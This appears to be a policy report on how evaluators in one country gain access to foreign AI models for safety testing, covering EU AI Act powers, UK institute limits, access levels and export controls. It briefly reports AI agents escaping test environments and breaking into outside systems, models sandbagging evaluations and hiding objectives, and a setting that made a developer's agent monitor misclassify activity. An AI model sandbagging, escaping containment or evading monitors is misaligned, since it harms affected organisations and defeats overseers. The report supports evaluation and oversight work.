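# Cross-border access to AI models for safety evaluation under conflicting national laws

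## Inspecting a foreign AI model: the parties and the conflict

The problem of cross-border access to AI models arises when an organization wants to test an AI system for dangers and the company that built it is in another country. Governments, public research institutes and private firms all do such testing, and they need the developer to give them at least a connection to the model and sometimes a copy of it. The developer may refuse for commercial reasons, or it may have little choice because its own government restricts what it can show to foreigners. If a second government demands what the first restricts, the company has no obvious way to obey both.

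Both halves of that situation took legal form in the summer of 2026. In June the US Commerce Secretary ordered Anthropic, an American developer, to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two of its models. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, examines that episode. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) followed in July. It lets the Commission order a developer to provide access to a model, including the numbers it consists of.

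### The model and the test

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. The models at issue here are also general-purpose, meaning the same model can write software, draft letters and answer questions about chemistry. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) traces "general-purpose AI" as a legal category to the EU's AI Act of 2024, whose definition requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform many distinct tasks competently.

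Developers train such a model with a program that processes huge quantities of text and other data. The program keeps adjusting a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's output is good. The weights are sensitive because they are stored as computer files. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run the model, alter it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall a copy.

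Most customers never receive a model's weights. They use the model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their software send queries to the developer's servers and receive answers. The developer can log the queries, refuse some of them, or close the account. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download. According to RUSI, models from the Chinese company Alibaba are the most downloaded family on Hugging Face, a website where developers post such files. An evaluator can download these models without anyone's permission. Problems with access arise when the developer keeps the weights private.

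*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) defines AI evaluation as empirical assessment that aims to establish a model's safety properties, capabilities and risks. Its methods include red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to make it misbehave, and benchmarking, in which they score it on a fixed set of tasks. Testers want to know, for example, whether the model could help someone build a chemical or biological weapon, whether it can break into computer networks, and whether it resists correction or shutdown. Schwab and colleagues list all three among the risks that recent general-purpose models carry and narrow, single-task systems do not.

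In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported nineteen events, across ten evaluation runs, in which AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) took unsanctioned action against real systems or people.

Safety evaluators want access to the model itself because examining the products built on it, which are what the public uses, is not enough. Schwab and colleagues explain that training fixes a model's capabilities, every product inherits them, and no single product reveals them all. A regulator who examines a hospital's chatbot, for example, learns almost nothing about whether the underlying model can write malware. Evaluators can answer some questions through an API connection, but others require the weights or a view of the model's internal workings.

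### Who is asking

What happens when a developer says no depends on the kind of evaluator that asked.

The EU AI Office is a regulator within the European Commission. Under *Article 92* of the AI Act, it may evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the developer complies with the Act, if the documents the Office has gathered are not enough, or to investigate EU-wide risks. The Commission can request access to the model through an API or other technical means, and it can fine a developer that fails to provide it.

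AISI, which the British government set up in 2023, cannot compel developers to take part in its tests. It tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and risk of misuse (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026), often before release. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out that the institute depends on developers' goodwill and that only new legislation could change this. They also credit its pre-release tests with finding dozens of vulnerabilities. Voluntary cooperation has therefore achieved a great deal, but developers can withdraw it.

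AISI's position is much more common. Schwab and colleagues mapped the rules of twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, that host no frontier developer. They found no binding duty outside the EU for developers to have their models evaluated, and almost every evaluation body they identified lacked the power to act on its own results.

Private evaluators are companies and nonprofits, such as the British firm Apollo Research, that test models by agreement with the developer. They have no statutory or government backing. As Adan and colleagues note, developers decide who gets access and in what form. Researchers who probe a model uninvited risk losing their access or receiving legal threats. Private evaluators also have no settled standard to appeal to. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access", but RUSI observes that the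 code does not define the phrase.

Adan and colleagues count an evaluation as independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and results and can publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their equipment. They also require that evaluators be able to run and repeat the tests and continue the work over time. An evaluator whose only access is an account that the developer can close will struggle to meet these conditions, even if its staff are honest.

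The roles of these bodies can overlap. The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, so a private firm could end up working with the legal authority of the AI Act. However, according to RUSI, developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access precisely because it is a regulator. They are more willing to give access to an institute that cannot fine anyone.

### Rules travel further than inspectors

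Every case of this kind involves at least two states. The home state is the country whose law binds the developer and may forbid it to disclose the model. The evaluating state is the country whose regulator, institute or private evaluator seeks access. When AISI tests an American model, the United States is the home state and Britain is the evaluating state. The EU can take either role because, although it is not a state, it makes and enforces law like one here.

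ERA's *Third country*, a glossary entry from the EU's railway agency, defines a "third country" as any country that is not a member of the Union. The term, common in EU documents, is easily mistaken for a third party to a dispute. The United States and China are third countries, and so is Britain since it left the Union. The term matters because *Article 2* of the AI Act applies the Act to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, including developers established in a third country.

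Can the EU really do that to a company in California? It can, up to a point, and the point lies between two things that lawyers both call jurisdiction. ASIL, the American Society of International Law, follows an influential American restatement of the law in distinguishing jurisdiction to prescribe, which is a state's ability to make its law apply to people and conduct, from jurisdiction to enforce, which is its ability to compel obedience or punish disobedience. (Between them sits jurisdiction to adjudicate, the power to bring someone before a court.)

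Jurisdiction to prescribe can extend to companies based abroad. H2O's *Territorial Principle*, part of an open legal casebook, reproduces two of the accepted grounds from the newer edition of the same restatement. A state may make law for persons, property and conduct within its territory, and for conduct that has a substantial effect there. Wherever its head office is, a developer that sells a model to customers in Berlin is doing business in the EU, and its model affects people there.

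Under international law, a state has no jurisdiction to enforce its laws on another state's territory unless that state consents or a treaty or customary rule allows it. The AI Act may entitle the Commission to see a model's weights, but Commission officials would still need American consent to enter a data centre in Oregon and copy them.

The evaluating state can put pressure on the company from its own side of the border. It can order the developer to provide access, fine it for refusing, pursue assets within reach, and in some circumstances keep the model off the market. How well this works depends on what the developer has to lose there. A firm with offices and large revenues in Europe will take a Commission decision seriously, but one that has never sold anything there probably falls outside the Act and would have little to fear from a fine that nobody could collect.

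Territorial limits are less of an obstacle to inspecting an AI model than to inspecting a factory, because someone in Brussels can test a model in Oregon remotely, as long as the developer keeps the connection open. But the home state can block remote access too. The June order against Anthropic covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees.

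The developer is then caught between a foreign government that controls access to a market and a home government whose police and courts can reach its staff and servers. This becomes a true conflict only where obeying one state's law necessarily breaks the other's and no licence, consent or other route is open. The home state may license an export that it would otherwise forbid, or an evaluating state that asks for the weights may accept less.

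### Why not leave the testing to the home state?

If American agencies test American models and Chinese agencies test Chinese ones, other countries could in principle use the results instead of running their own tests. The home state has a legitimate reason to prefer this, since every additional copy of the weights increases the risk of theft.

The other countries have less leverage, because American and Chinese companies build most of the leading models, but they face the risks too. Schwab and colleagues describe each as having to govern models built elsewhere, "by companies it cannot license or tax". Even France and Canada, whose companies Mistral and Cohere train their own general-purpose models, fell below the paper's threshold for hosting a frontier developer, based on estimates of the computing power those companies had used.

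A home state also tests for its own purposes. In September 2026 the White House asked the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their new models from AISI until US agencies had tested them. An official said the government wanted to make sure US systems were secure before anyone shared the models with partners (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). That aim is sensible, but it does little to protect British hospitals and banks in the meantime. Outsiders also cannot easily judge the American process, because the executive order that gave the government early access to new models uses a classified threshold to decide which models it covers. RUSI contrasts this with the EU's powers, which at least rest on a published statute.

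Taking part in tests led by other countries solves only part of the problem. In a 2025 exercise that an international network of safety institutes ran on AI agents, Kenyan researchers designed new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated and annotated test data in Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the work. Adan and colleagues found no documented case of Kenya running a model in the exercise, but note that this does not settle whether it could have repeated the tests alone. Kenya's contribution was valuable, but a country needs to be able to run the model if it wants to check a surprising result or ask a question that its partners did not think of.

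Anton Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues discuss at length, argues that countries without a frontier developer overestimate their strength. In his view, enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile, Washington treats control over domestic AI development as a strategic imperative, and these countries would do better to govern how people use AI within their borders. The political warning is hard to dismiss after the events of 2026. But following his advice would not much reduce the need for access, because a government that wants to regulate a model's use still has to find out what the model can do.

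### Three test cases

The demand for access and the obstacle to it can each be a binding law or something weaker. The conflict differs depending on the combination, and three cases cover the main ones.

In Case 1, the European Commission's AI Office demands the weights of a model that an American developer sells in Europe. The developer needs a US licence to release those weights to the Commission and does not have one. It faces a European fine if it refuses and American penalties if it complies.

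In Case 2, an American developer offers AISI a new model before release, and Washington asks the developer to wait until US agencies have tested it. AISI has no power to insist on access, and Washington has requested the delay but not ordered it. The case is modelled on the events of September 2026, when AISI regained its access after 17 days, by Cavanaugh and Camilleri's count.

In Case 3, an evaluator outside China seeks the unpublished weights of a Chinese model. The model falls under Chinese export restrictions, so the developer cannot simply send the files abroad, even if it would like an outside opinion.

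## What access a safety evaluation needs

The European Commission can order a developer to hand over a model's weights, but an evaluator may be able to test the model with less access. When the evaluator is in another country, the level of access can determine whether the evaluation is legal, because a ban on exporting weights may not cover the model's outputs.

### Black, grey and white boxes

The EU code does not define "appropriate access." To give the phrase a concrete meaning, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts access to a model into three levels of depth.

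Black-box access lets the evaluator send queries to a model and read its responses. It can include much more than an ordinary customer gets. The developer may supply a "helpful-only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer may also let the evaluator switch off the classifiers, which are separate programs that block dangerous prompts and answers. It may also show the chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering.

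Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's internals. The evaluator might see log-probabilities, which record how likely the model rated each possible next word, or some of the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the model computes as it processes a query. Unlike the weights, activations change with every query. Charnock and colleagues also include fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the evaluator supplies.

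With white-box access, the evaluator can view and change all the activations and can fine-tune the model towards any goal. The evaluator can also see the gradients, which measure how the output would shift if the model's internal numbers changed slightly.

Charnock and colleagues combine these depths with information about the model and time to work into three access levels. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. They match the levels to three standards in the EU code: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. The matching is their own interpretation, and they warn that following best practice may not be enough to comply. They allow at least 20 business days at the first two levels and more at the third, whereas Apollo Research and AISI had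 less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Other writers use the same labels differently. Charnock and colleagues put the raw chain of thought at AL1, while *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) puts it at AL2. A more serious disagreement is whether white-box access includes the weights. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes them. Charnock and colleagues leave them off their list and point out that a developer can offer white-box methods through an API while keeping the weights on its own servers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) calls this "de facto white-box" access, meaning that the evaluator can run any process on the model but cannot copy it. A regulator that demands "white-box access" may or may not be demanding an export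 of the weights, so it would do better to list the items it wants.

### What lies behind a refusal

Suppose an evaluator uses a public API to ask a model for help growing a dangerous virus, and the model refuses. The evaluator learns little beyond the refusal itself. A classifier may have blocked the question, or training may have taught the model to refuse, and in either case the model might not have been able to help. Public access is good for testing whether ordinary users can get around the safeguards, but poor for finding out what the model could do without them. It also comes too late to inform the decision to release the model.

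After a refusal, the evaluator can repeat the question to a helpful-only version of the model with the classifiers off. If the model then gives correct instructions, the refusal had hidden a capability. Incorrect instructions are harder to interpret. The model may lack the capability, the evaluator may have worded the question poorly, or the model may be sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability on a test.

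The chain of thought can help distinguish these explanations. If the model works out a correct method and then gives a wrong answer, ignorance does not explain the error. But the visible reasoning may not contain everything that shaped the answer.

Fine-tuning can reveal hidden abilities that prompting misses. In the experiment behind *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and a second team could not reliably identify the sandbaggers. Black-box methods failed because the sandbagging models imitated a weaker model too well. Better prompts did not reliably bring out the hidden ability, but fine-tuning did, and a single correct demonstration of the task was enough. However, fine-tuning sometimes improved honest models too, so a jump in the score did not prove that a model had been hiding anything. An evaluator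 can accept that ambiguity when measuring the worst that the virus model could do in the wrong hands, but not when trying to establish that the model deceived its testers.

An evaluator with access to a model's activations can look for deception directly by training a probe, a small separate program, to recognise the activations that accompany false answers. Training the probe requires examples of known lies, which may differ in kind from the lies the evaluator most needs to detect.

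If the developer really lets an evaluator run any process on its servers, a copy of the weights mainly adds independence rather than new measurements. An evaluator with its own copy can repeat a test years later, and the developer cannot watch the work or close the account. This independence is valuable to a regulator investigating a company it distrusts. Relying on the developer's servers also has a practical problem, since as of January 2026 Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator that had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

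None of these tests would reveal whether the developer follows its own safety rules, so evaluators also need access to documents and staff. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance. The first is a review through an API that lasts a few weeks or months. It can find dangerous capabilities that standard tests bring out, but reviewers take the company's statements largely at face value. At the second level, auditors spend months reading decision records and interviewing staff. They can spot gaps between policy and practice, but they still assume that the company is not actively deceiving them.

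Two visits in 2026 tested this kind of access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how one employee of METR, a nonprofit evaluator, spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. The visit revealed that changing one software setting made the system misclassify the agents' activity, which made that activity much less likely to be monitored. METR thought an outsider would have had little chance of noticing this.

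The second visit, to OpenAI, followed an incident in which the company's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Three researchers had six days to investigate. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that they had to keep to seven questions agreed beforehand and that, even on site, they had no black-box access to the main model involved, so they could not query it.

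### How much shallow access misses

The case against relying on queries alone goes back to a 2024 paper by Stephen Casper and others, *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. Evaluators can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and their choice of inputs biases what they find. Tlaie and Farrell compare evaluating a model only through queries to doing biology without a microscope.

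Goyal and colleagues cite an auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data uncovered the model's hidden objective, while a team with only API access did not. Their own experiments, published in November 2026, found that how much each kind of access adds depends heavily on the question being investigated.

The lie-detection experiments used four models with published weights, from the Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Each probe received a score, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation of lies from honest replies. With 3,000 transcripts but no view inside the model, the average score was 0.90. With only 100 transcripts and the activations from one layer (one of the model's successive stages of calculation), it was 0.92. Using 3,000 transcripts and one layer raised the score to 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less.

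Those figures suggest that an evaluator could ask for only one layer's activations, which would be much easier to negotiate. But the probes did badly on unfamiliar kinds of lies, so passing such a test is weak evidence that a model is honest. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 on the kind of lie used in training to 0.67 on new kinds. For one new kind, the score fell to about the level of guessing, and deeper access made the results for that kind worse.

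In another experiment, on small classifiers built for the purpose, a dishonest developer answered a query with the model's response to a different input. A probe that saw only the final prediction detected the swap no better than chance, however much data it had, but access to the model's internals helped. This is a concern for testing from another country, because a remote evaluator has to trust that the answers come from the right model. They may not, even without fraud. Brundage and colleagues report that overloaded providers sometimes substitute a weaker version without telling the evaluator.

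For a fairness test, by contrast, more queries and a larger probe mattered more than access to the internals, because the test compared a model's average predictions for two groups and the outputs already contained that information. Charnock and colleagues doubt that one aspect of access can replace another, noting that queries will probably miss hidden backdoors. Goyal and colleagues find that more data can make up for shallow access to some extent. The two positions are compatible if the evaluator first decides what the evaluation needs to find out. Extra queries are a fair substitute for deeper access when the question is about average outputs, but they become a poor substitute if the model or its developer may be hiding something.

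Outside evaluators currently get less access than either view calls for. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues found that these evaluators mostly had black-box access and rarely, if ever, saw model internals or training data. Brundage's team knew of no third-party testing of a Chinese system before its release.

### What deeper access puts at risk

Developers resist deeper access because it exposes trade secrets and because someone might steal the model. Even with modest grey-box access, an evaluator can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design. Remote access also depends on passwords and keys, and an attacker who steals them can do whatever the evaluator could.

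Hurel and colleagues set out these risks for a taskforce at RUSI. They held three online workshops between October and December 2025 and drew on 39 experts, including staff of frontier developers, evaluators and security specialists. Google supported the project. They considered only closed models and private evaluators, so their ratings do not cover a regulator such as the AI Office.

The taskforce identified seven risks: theft of the model, reconstruction of its capabilities from knowledge of how the developer built it, manipulation of the model, bypassing its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after permission ends. It rated how much each type of access contributes to each risk.

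Every type of access carried some risk. Query access was rated high-risk only for bypassing safeguards, although it also allows distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on the answers. Permission to read a model's internals, including its weights, was rated high-risk for theft and accidental exposure. Permission to change the internals was the riskiest, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant a backdoor. Stolen credentials and forgotten accounts increased the risk at every level, and the remedies include ordinary measures such as logins that expire automatically.

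These ratings are expert judgements. Hurel and colleagues call them indicative and say some of the threats are hypothetical. Many of their examples come from outside evaluation. The most relevant is Meta's release of its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, after which the full model, including its weights, appeared on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a strong argument against sending out copies of the weights, but it is much less relevant to access through an API.

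The assessments seem to disagree about fine-tuning. It counts as changing the model, which the taskforce rated riskiest, yet Charnock and colleagues include it in AL2, a level they consider "clearly within reach" and unlikely to pose significant security risks. Much of the risk depends on the set-up. The taskforce itself recommends sandboxed fine-tuning, in which the evaluator works in an isolated environment. If the altered copy stays there and the developer deletes it afterwards, the product customers use does not change.

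### What crosses the border

A developer that wants to protect its weights can give the evaluator access through an API or in person. Secure enclaves may eventually allow deeper remote tests with less exposure. Keeping the weights with the developer does not remove every legal problem, however. Brundage and colleagues note that the law often protects sensitive model outputs, for instance on nuclear technology, and that export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see. Those controls could apply even to a visiting inspector who takes nothing away.

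A government institute's test questions can be sensitive too, because they may reveal what it knows about weapons or which attacks it fears. Developers often decline to promise not to train on evaluation data. Sending tests abroad for others to run does avoid moving the model. Adan and colleagues found that in all three published joint exercises of the safety institutes' network, the institutes that led also ran the models.

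In Case 1, the AI Office is asking for the only item below that sends the weights across the border. AISI's work in Case 2 can involve more than queries, since OpenAI and Anthropic have also shown it details of their safeguards. The evaluator in Case 3 wants the weights, but might learn much of what it needs from activations if the Chinese developer could lawfully provide them. The entries assume that the developer keeps the model on servers in its home state. If it serves foreign customers from a data centre abroad, it has already moved a copy of the weights out of that state.

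| Kind of access | What enters the home state | What leaves the home state |
|---|---|---|
| Queries through a public API | Prompts | Filtered answers |
| Queries with safeguards removed (AL1) | Prompts, including sensitive test questions | Unfiltered answers, possibly with hazardous instructions |
| Visible reasoning (AL1) | Prompts | Answers and the chain of thought |
| Fine-tuning through an API (AL2) | Training examples and prompts | The altered model's answers and, if allowed, log-probabilities; the altered weights stay |
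| Activations and gradients through an API (AL3) | Prompts and instructions for tests | Activations, gradients and test results; the weights stay |
| A copy of the weights | Nothing beyond the request | The weights, and with them the ability to run and alter the model |
| Documents and remote interviews | Requests and questions | Documents and technical knowledge |
| Work at the developer's offices | People | Reports, approved notes and what the visitors remember |

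## Legal powers to demand access

Most governments that want to test a foreign model have to ask for access, but the EU can demand it under four articles of the AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce these articles since 2 August 2026, and the implementing regulation it adopted that July sets out how the demands work.

### From a document request to a fine

The Commission will usually start with documents. Under Article 91 it can request the technical documentation that the Act requires developers to keep, and anything else it needs to judge whether they comply. It can fine a developer simply for refusing such a request, as Stan notes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

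If the documents are not enough, Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate the model after consulting the AI Board, which is made up of member state representatives. The Office may also hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about the company's own tests and safeguards. This is the obvious time for a developer to mention that it needs an export licence.

Article 93 allows the Commission to request that a developer comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has revealed, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer offers commitments of its own, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action.

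Article 101 allows the Commission to fine a developer that intentionally or negligently withholds information, denies access or ignores a measure under Article 93. The maximum fine is 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. A developer that withholds its weights because American law forbids their release is still withholding them intentionally.

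Under these articles, the AI Office has to rely on the developer to give it access to the system. Its officials cannot enter a building and copy files, whereas EU competition inspectors can search a company's offices.

### What the Commission can order

Article 92 mentions only APIs and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", but Article 2 of the European Commission's implementing regulation gives a much longer list. An order may cover the model's weights, its source code, its hosting infrastructure, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. It may extend to every level of access that the developer's own employees have, or go further.

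The regulation refers to "access to model weights" and does not specify that the Commission must receive a copy. Officials could perhaps examine the weights on the developer's servers instead. That reading would help a developer that cannot export the files, although letting someone in Brussels read them remotely might also count as an export.

Each order must specify the technical means, the components of the model and the conditions of access. It may also set minimum speeds, without which a developer could frustrate a test of many thousands of queries by providing a slow connection. The developer must ensure that no "technical or other constraints" materially impede the evaluation. That wording is broad enough to cover a condition in a foreign export licence, such as a rule that only certain nationals may handle the model.

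The main limit on these powers is that the access demanded must be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives. For instance, a fairness test would hardly justify a demand for model weights, but a suspicion that the developer has hidden something might.

The Commission may also require the developer to disable any logging that could track the Commission's use of the model, as far as this is necessary to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. A developer that could read the logs would learn the test questions and could train the model to do well on them. But developers also use logs to detect when someone has stolen an evaluator's password, and a home state that had licensed the access would probably want a record of it. The regulation does not provide for a compromise, such as a sealed log held by a third party.

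The Commission sets the deadline separately in each order, and the developer must provide access by then and "without undue delay". A developer that needs longer must apply for an extension before the deadline and give reasons. The Commission then considers whether the developer has substantiated the request and whether an extension would harm the investigation. A pending licence application looks like a good reason for a few extra weeks, but a much weaker one for an indefinite delay if the home government never answers.

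How useful these powers are depends on the people who exercise them. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

### Outside experts and secrecy

When the Commission uses outside experts for the testing, it may choose them through an open call, from a standing list, or directly from the Act's scientific panel, a body of independent specialists that advises the AI Office.

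Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether they share owners, managers, staff or resources with a developer. It must also consider any contracts between the two over at least the previous twelve months. This could be awkward for private evaluators, because the firms that know frontier models best have usually learned about them by working with developers. A recent contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but the developer can object in writing if it thinks they fail the Act's criteria.

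Experts must keep what they learn confidential and maintain security protocols throughout their appointment. Article 78 of the Act, on confidentiality, requires authorities to request only the data they strictly need, protect it, and delete it when they no longer need it. Experts must also observe the duty of professional secrecy in the EU's founding treaties, which continues after an official leaves the job.

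These rules should be fairly reassuring to a developer worried about its trade secrets, but they may not reassure its home government. This is because the implementing regulation does not restrict experts by nationality and gives the home state no say in who sees the weights or where they go.

### No exemption for foreign law

Neither these four articles nor the implementing regulation excuses a developer from complying when another country's law forbids it. A developer in that position has to rely on the Commission's discretion.

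A developer can argue that the Commission should take account of a foreign prohibition on access, but the Commission can still insist on access. When the Commission sets a deadline, it must have regard to all relevant elements of fact and law and "all the interests concerned", which leaves room to consider the prohibition. Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate, so a developer that applied for a licence and offered other forms of access should expect a smaller fine than one that refused outright.

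### The first requests, and models that nobody sells

By September 2026 the Commission had sent its first formal requests for information, using the mildest of its powers under the Act. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) links to an Agence Europe report that more than 30 AI providers received them. The requests covered how developers secure their models, whether they allow independent external testing, and how they monitor models after release. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, said such requests are not enough on their own to enforce the Act.

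The AI Office also wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents, in which their models escaped from tests and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the Office judged these documents insufficient, according to a Euronews report described in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). The Office wanted more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected EU-based organisations.

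*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, and that these could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents, which happened during testing. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels whom Soares interviewed, calls the Act "product legislation" built around placing something on the market. On that view, the AI Office has little authority over a model that the company has not yet offered to anyone.

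The Commission says developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce each model's systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The exclusion in Article 2 does not extend to "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a deliberate trial of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a simulated environment. An accidental escape in which a model breaks into a real company's servers does not fit this definition well, even though it reaches systems outside the laboratory.

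The Commission has the better case when the developer later sells the model in Europe, since poor risk assessment during training then affects a product on the EU market. Its case is much weaker for a model that the developer only uses internally. Such a model may be just as dangerous, so this is a gap in the Act. The dispute also means that the EU cannot count on getting access before release.

### Britain has to ask

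The AI Security Institute (AISI) cannot compel access and has not been campaigning for the power to do so. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026) stated that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wanted to contribute to shared technical standards instead.

*Guardrails for growth* (HC 689), published in November 2026 by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety. The second is the lack of statutory powers for model access. The committee praises AISI's work but points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access before release, or any action when the government and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

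The committee made recommendations on all ten gaps and called on the government to explain how existing and new laws would fit together. It also suggested that Britain may need a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, and an international convention on AI safety.

*Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government had already tabled a clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham set out new principles for AI safety, many of which were in the committee's report, according to its chair, Liam Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Principles alone do not give AISI a right to access models.

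The committee describes the American and Chinese companies that build most of the leading models as "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". This is roughly accurate for enforcement, where Britain would face the same limits as the EU and have less leverage because its market is smaller. But it understates Britain's power to make laws that apply to companies selling there.

A statutory power would still have changed Case 2. The developer could have told the White House that British law required it to provide access and that no law prevented it from doing so. The White House might then have backed down, or it might have turned its request into an order, which could have replaced a brief diplomatic problem with a conflict of laws.

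### Trade treaties and source code

Some trade agreements limit what a government can demand from foreign software companies. Negotiators wanted to stop governments from requiring companies to hand over their source code as a condition of entering a market.

Article 19.16 of the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, bars each country from making access to source code a condition for importing, distributing, selling or using software owned by a person of another member country. The ban also covers any algorithm expressed in the code. A regulator or court may still require the code for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action or judicial proceeding, subject to safeguards against unauthorised disclosure.

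The CPTPP, a Pacific trade agreement that Britain joined in 2024, has a similar ban in Article 14.17. The ban covers only mass-market software and excludes software used for critical infrastructure. A government may require changes to source code to make the software comply with its laws, but the article has no express exception for regulators' investigations. A government that wanted to see the code would have to rely on the treaty's general exceptions.

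The EU has accepted comparable bans in Article 8.73 of its agreement with Japan and Article 207 of its agreement with the UK. These bans are wider because they are not limited to conditions for entering the market. The exceptions in the UK agreement cover demands by courts, competition authorities, and regulators that protect users' safety online. A test for chemical weapons knowledge fits the last exception awkwardly, so the Commission might need to rely on the general exceptions for public security.

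Model weights probably do not count as source code. People write source code and can read it, whereas weights come out of training and contain no readable instructions. The USMCA's reference to algorithms does not obviously change this, because the agreement defines an algorithm as a defined sequence of steps, and in an AI model those steps are in the short program that runs the weights.

The developer's best counterargument is that the negotiators' purpose was to protect the valuable secret inside a piece of software, which for an AI company is mostly in the weights. But treaty interpretation starts from the ordinary meaning of the words, so this argument is hard to win. The implementing regulation also lists source code and weights as separate items.

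Because of that separation, a developer could argue that the Commission exceeded its powers when it added weights to the list, since the Act mentions source code but not weights. The argument is weak, because the Act introduces source code with the word "including", which leaves room for other things.

Even if weights counted as source code, these treaties would not help the American developer in Case 1, because the EU is not a member of the USMCA or the CPTPP and has no comparable source code agreement with the United States. But the USMCA exception is politically useful to the Commission, because it shows that the United States has accepted in principle that a foreign regulator may inspect an American company's code during an investigation.

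### If the developer refuses

In Case 1 the model is already on sale in Europe, so the argument about unreleased models does not arise either.

The developer's best first step is to ask for a narrower order during the structured dialogue. The Office would then have to consider whether it could answer its questions by remotely fine-tuning the model and viewing its activations. If the Office still wants the weights, the developer can apply for a licence and request more time.

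Once the deadline passes, the Commission can open proceedings and send the developer its preliminary findings. The developer gets at least 21 days to respond in writing before the Commission decides on a fine. The developer can then challenge the fine before the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. The Commission has five years to impose a fine. Each new request for access restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years, and a court case pauses it.

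Article 93 also lets the Commission request that the developer restrict or withdraw the model, and losing the European market may cost a company more than the fine. Article 5 of the implementing regulation allows interim measures before proceedings open, including an order to keep a model off the market. The Commission must first make a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the Act and show an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest. Refusing access may well count as the breach. Urgency is harder to show, because the Commission wants the weights in order to find out how dangerous the model is. It would need other evidence, such as a serious incident or alarming results from tests through the public API.

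The Commission is in a stronger position if the developer serves its European customers from a data centre in the EU, because the regulation expressly covers the infrastructure that hosts the model. But American export rules may still apply to the copy of the weights held there, and the company's staff would have to give access to the system.

If they will not, the Commission can make refusal very expensive, but it cannot obtain the weights by itself.

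## Export controls and government requests that block access

A developer that refuses a foreign regulator access to a model may be obeying its own government. That government can impose an export control, which makes it illegal to share the model without a licence, or it can ask the company not to share it. The United States did both in 2026, and in October China proposed export controls on its most capable models.

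### How an export control works

Export controls require a licence for some transfers, depending on what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and how they will use it. The exporter has to work out for itself whether it needs a licence. If it does, it applies to its government and waits for a decision before making the transfer.

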